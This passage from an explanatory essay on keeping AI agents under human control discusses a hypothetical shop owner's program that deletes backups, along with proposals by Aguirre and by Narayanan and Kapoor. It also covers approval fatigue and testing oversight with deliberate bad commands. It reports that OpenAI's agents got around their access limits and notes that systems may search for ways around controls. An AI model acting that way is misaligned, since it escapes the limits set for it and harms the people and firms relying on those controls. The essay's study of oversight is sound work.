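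The shop owner's program is a problem for this rule because autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add. An inspector who examined the language model by itself would find a permitted tool, but twenty lines of code would turn it into a system the rule forbids. Aguirre also wants legal limits on computing power and strict liability for dangerous systems. Limits on computing power could prevent the most capable models from being built, but they apply equally whether a person reads a model's answer or a program executes it. Liability could make the owner, or whoever sold her the program, more cautious.

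His rule holds up better when the missing property is generality. Even in the same loop, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins can't run a shop. But narrow systems are less useful, and this is where Branwen's commercial argument is most persuasive.

### Controlling it like other machines

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these proposals are more drastic than necessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to adapt to them. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, mostly with methods engineers already use, such as giving a program only the access it needs, monitoring and auditing it, and installing automatic cut-offs. They expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work, and they expect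 firms to have a commercial reason to do it well, since a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

This is probably the best advice for the shop. The owner can give her program an account that can delete photos but not backups, and have the storage company keep deleted files for 30 days. Both precautions work with any model, and she can check them without knowing how the model reaches its answers.

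OpenAI's agents were a harder test, because they got around the limits on their access. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better monitoring, one of their ordinary controls, might have stopped the agents. But the commercial incentive had not produced that monitoring in time, and much of the damage fell on another company. Ordinary controls will not be enough if the firms that have to apply them don't suffer the damage from a failure, or if a system searches for ways around them.

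### Pressing "yes" 300 times

The shop owner might instead require her approval before the program runs each command. On a busy day it sends her 300 requests in an hour, which leaves her 12 seconds for each. She doesn't understand most of the commands, and she presses "yes" to all of them.

The design puts her in charge by requiring her approval for every step, but she approves whatever the program proposes. She would have approved deleting the backups as readily as anything else, so she no longer directs the tool.

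Branwen expects approval to decay like this because people check a system less as they come to trust it. He also passes on a warning that a tool's summary may leave out the one drawback its user would have cared about. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* argued that following driving directions is usually safe, but that someone who follows a big, complicated plan without understanding it could bring about something they would never have chosen.

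Deliberate errors can test whether a person's approval is still a real check. The shop owner's program could occasionally propose a plainly bad command that it will not carry out, and record whether she refuses it. If she refuses 19 out of 20, she has real control over that kind of mistake, even if she has no idea how the model works. She needs to understand only what a command will do, which is much less than understanding the procedure that produced it. If she refuses just one out of 20, the approval button gives her almost no control over such mistakes. A guardrail could help by passing on only the riskiest requests. With three an hour, she would have 20 minutes for each, but she would depend on the guardrail to pick the right three.

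Sumner had more control over the translation of Bun than the shop owner had over her program, with far fewer approvals, because he knew what the finished program should do and had tests to check it. She approved everything but could judge almost none of it. She chose the goal and installed the program, so it would be reasonable to hold her responsible for the lost orders. But her fault would be setting up a program she could not supervise, since she never really decided anything about the backups.
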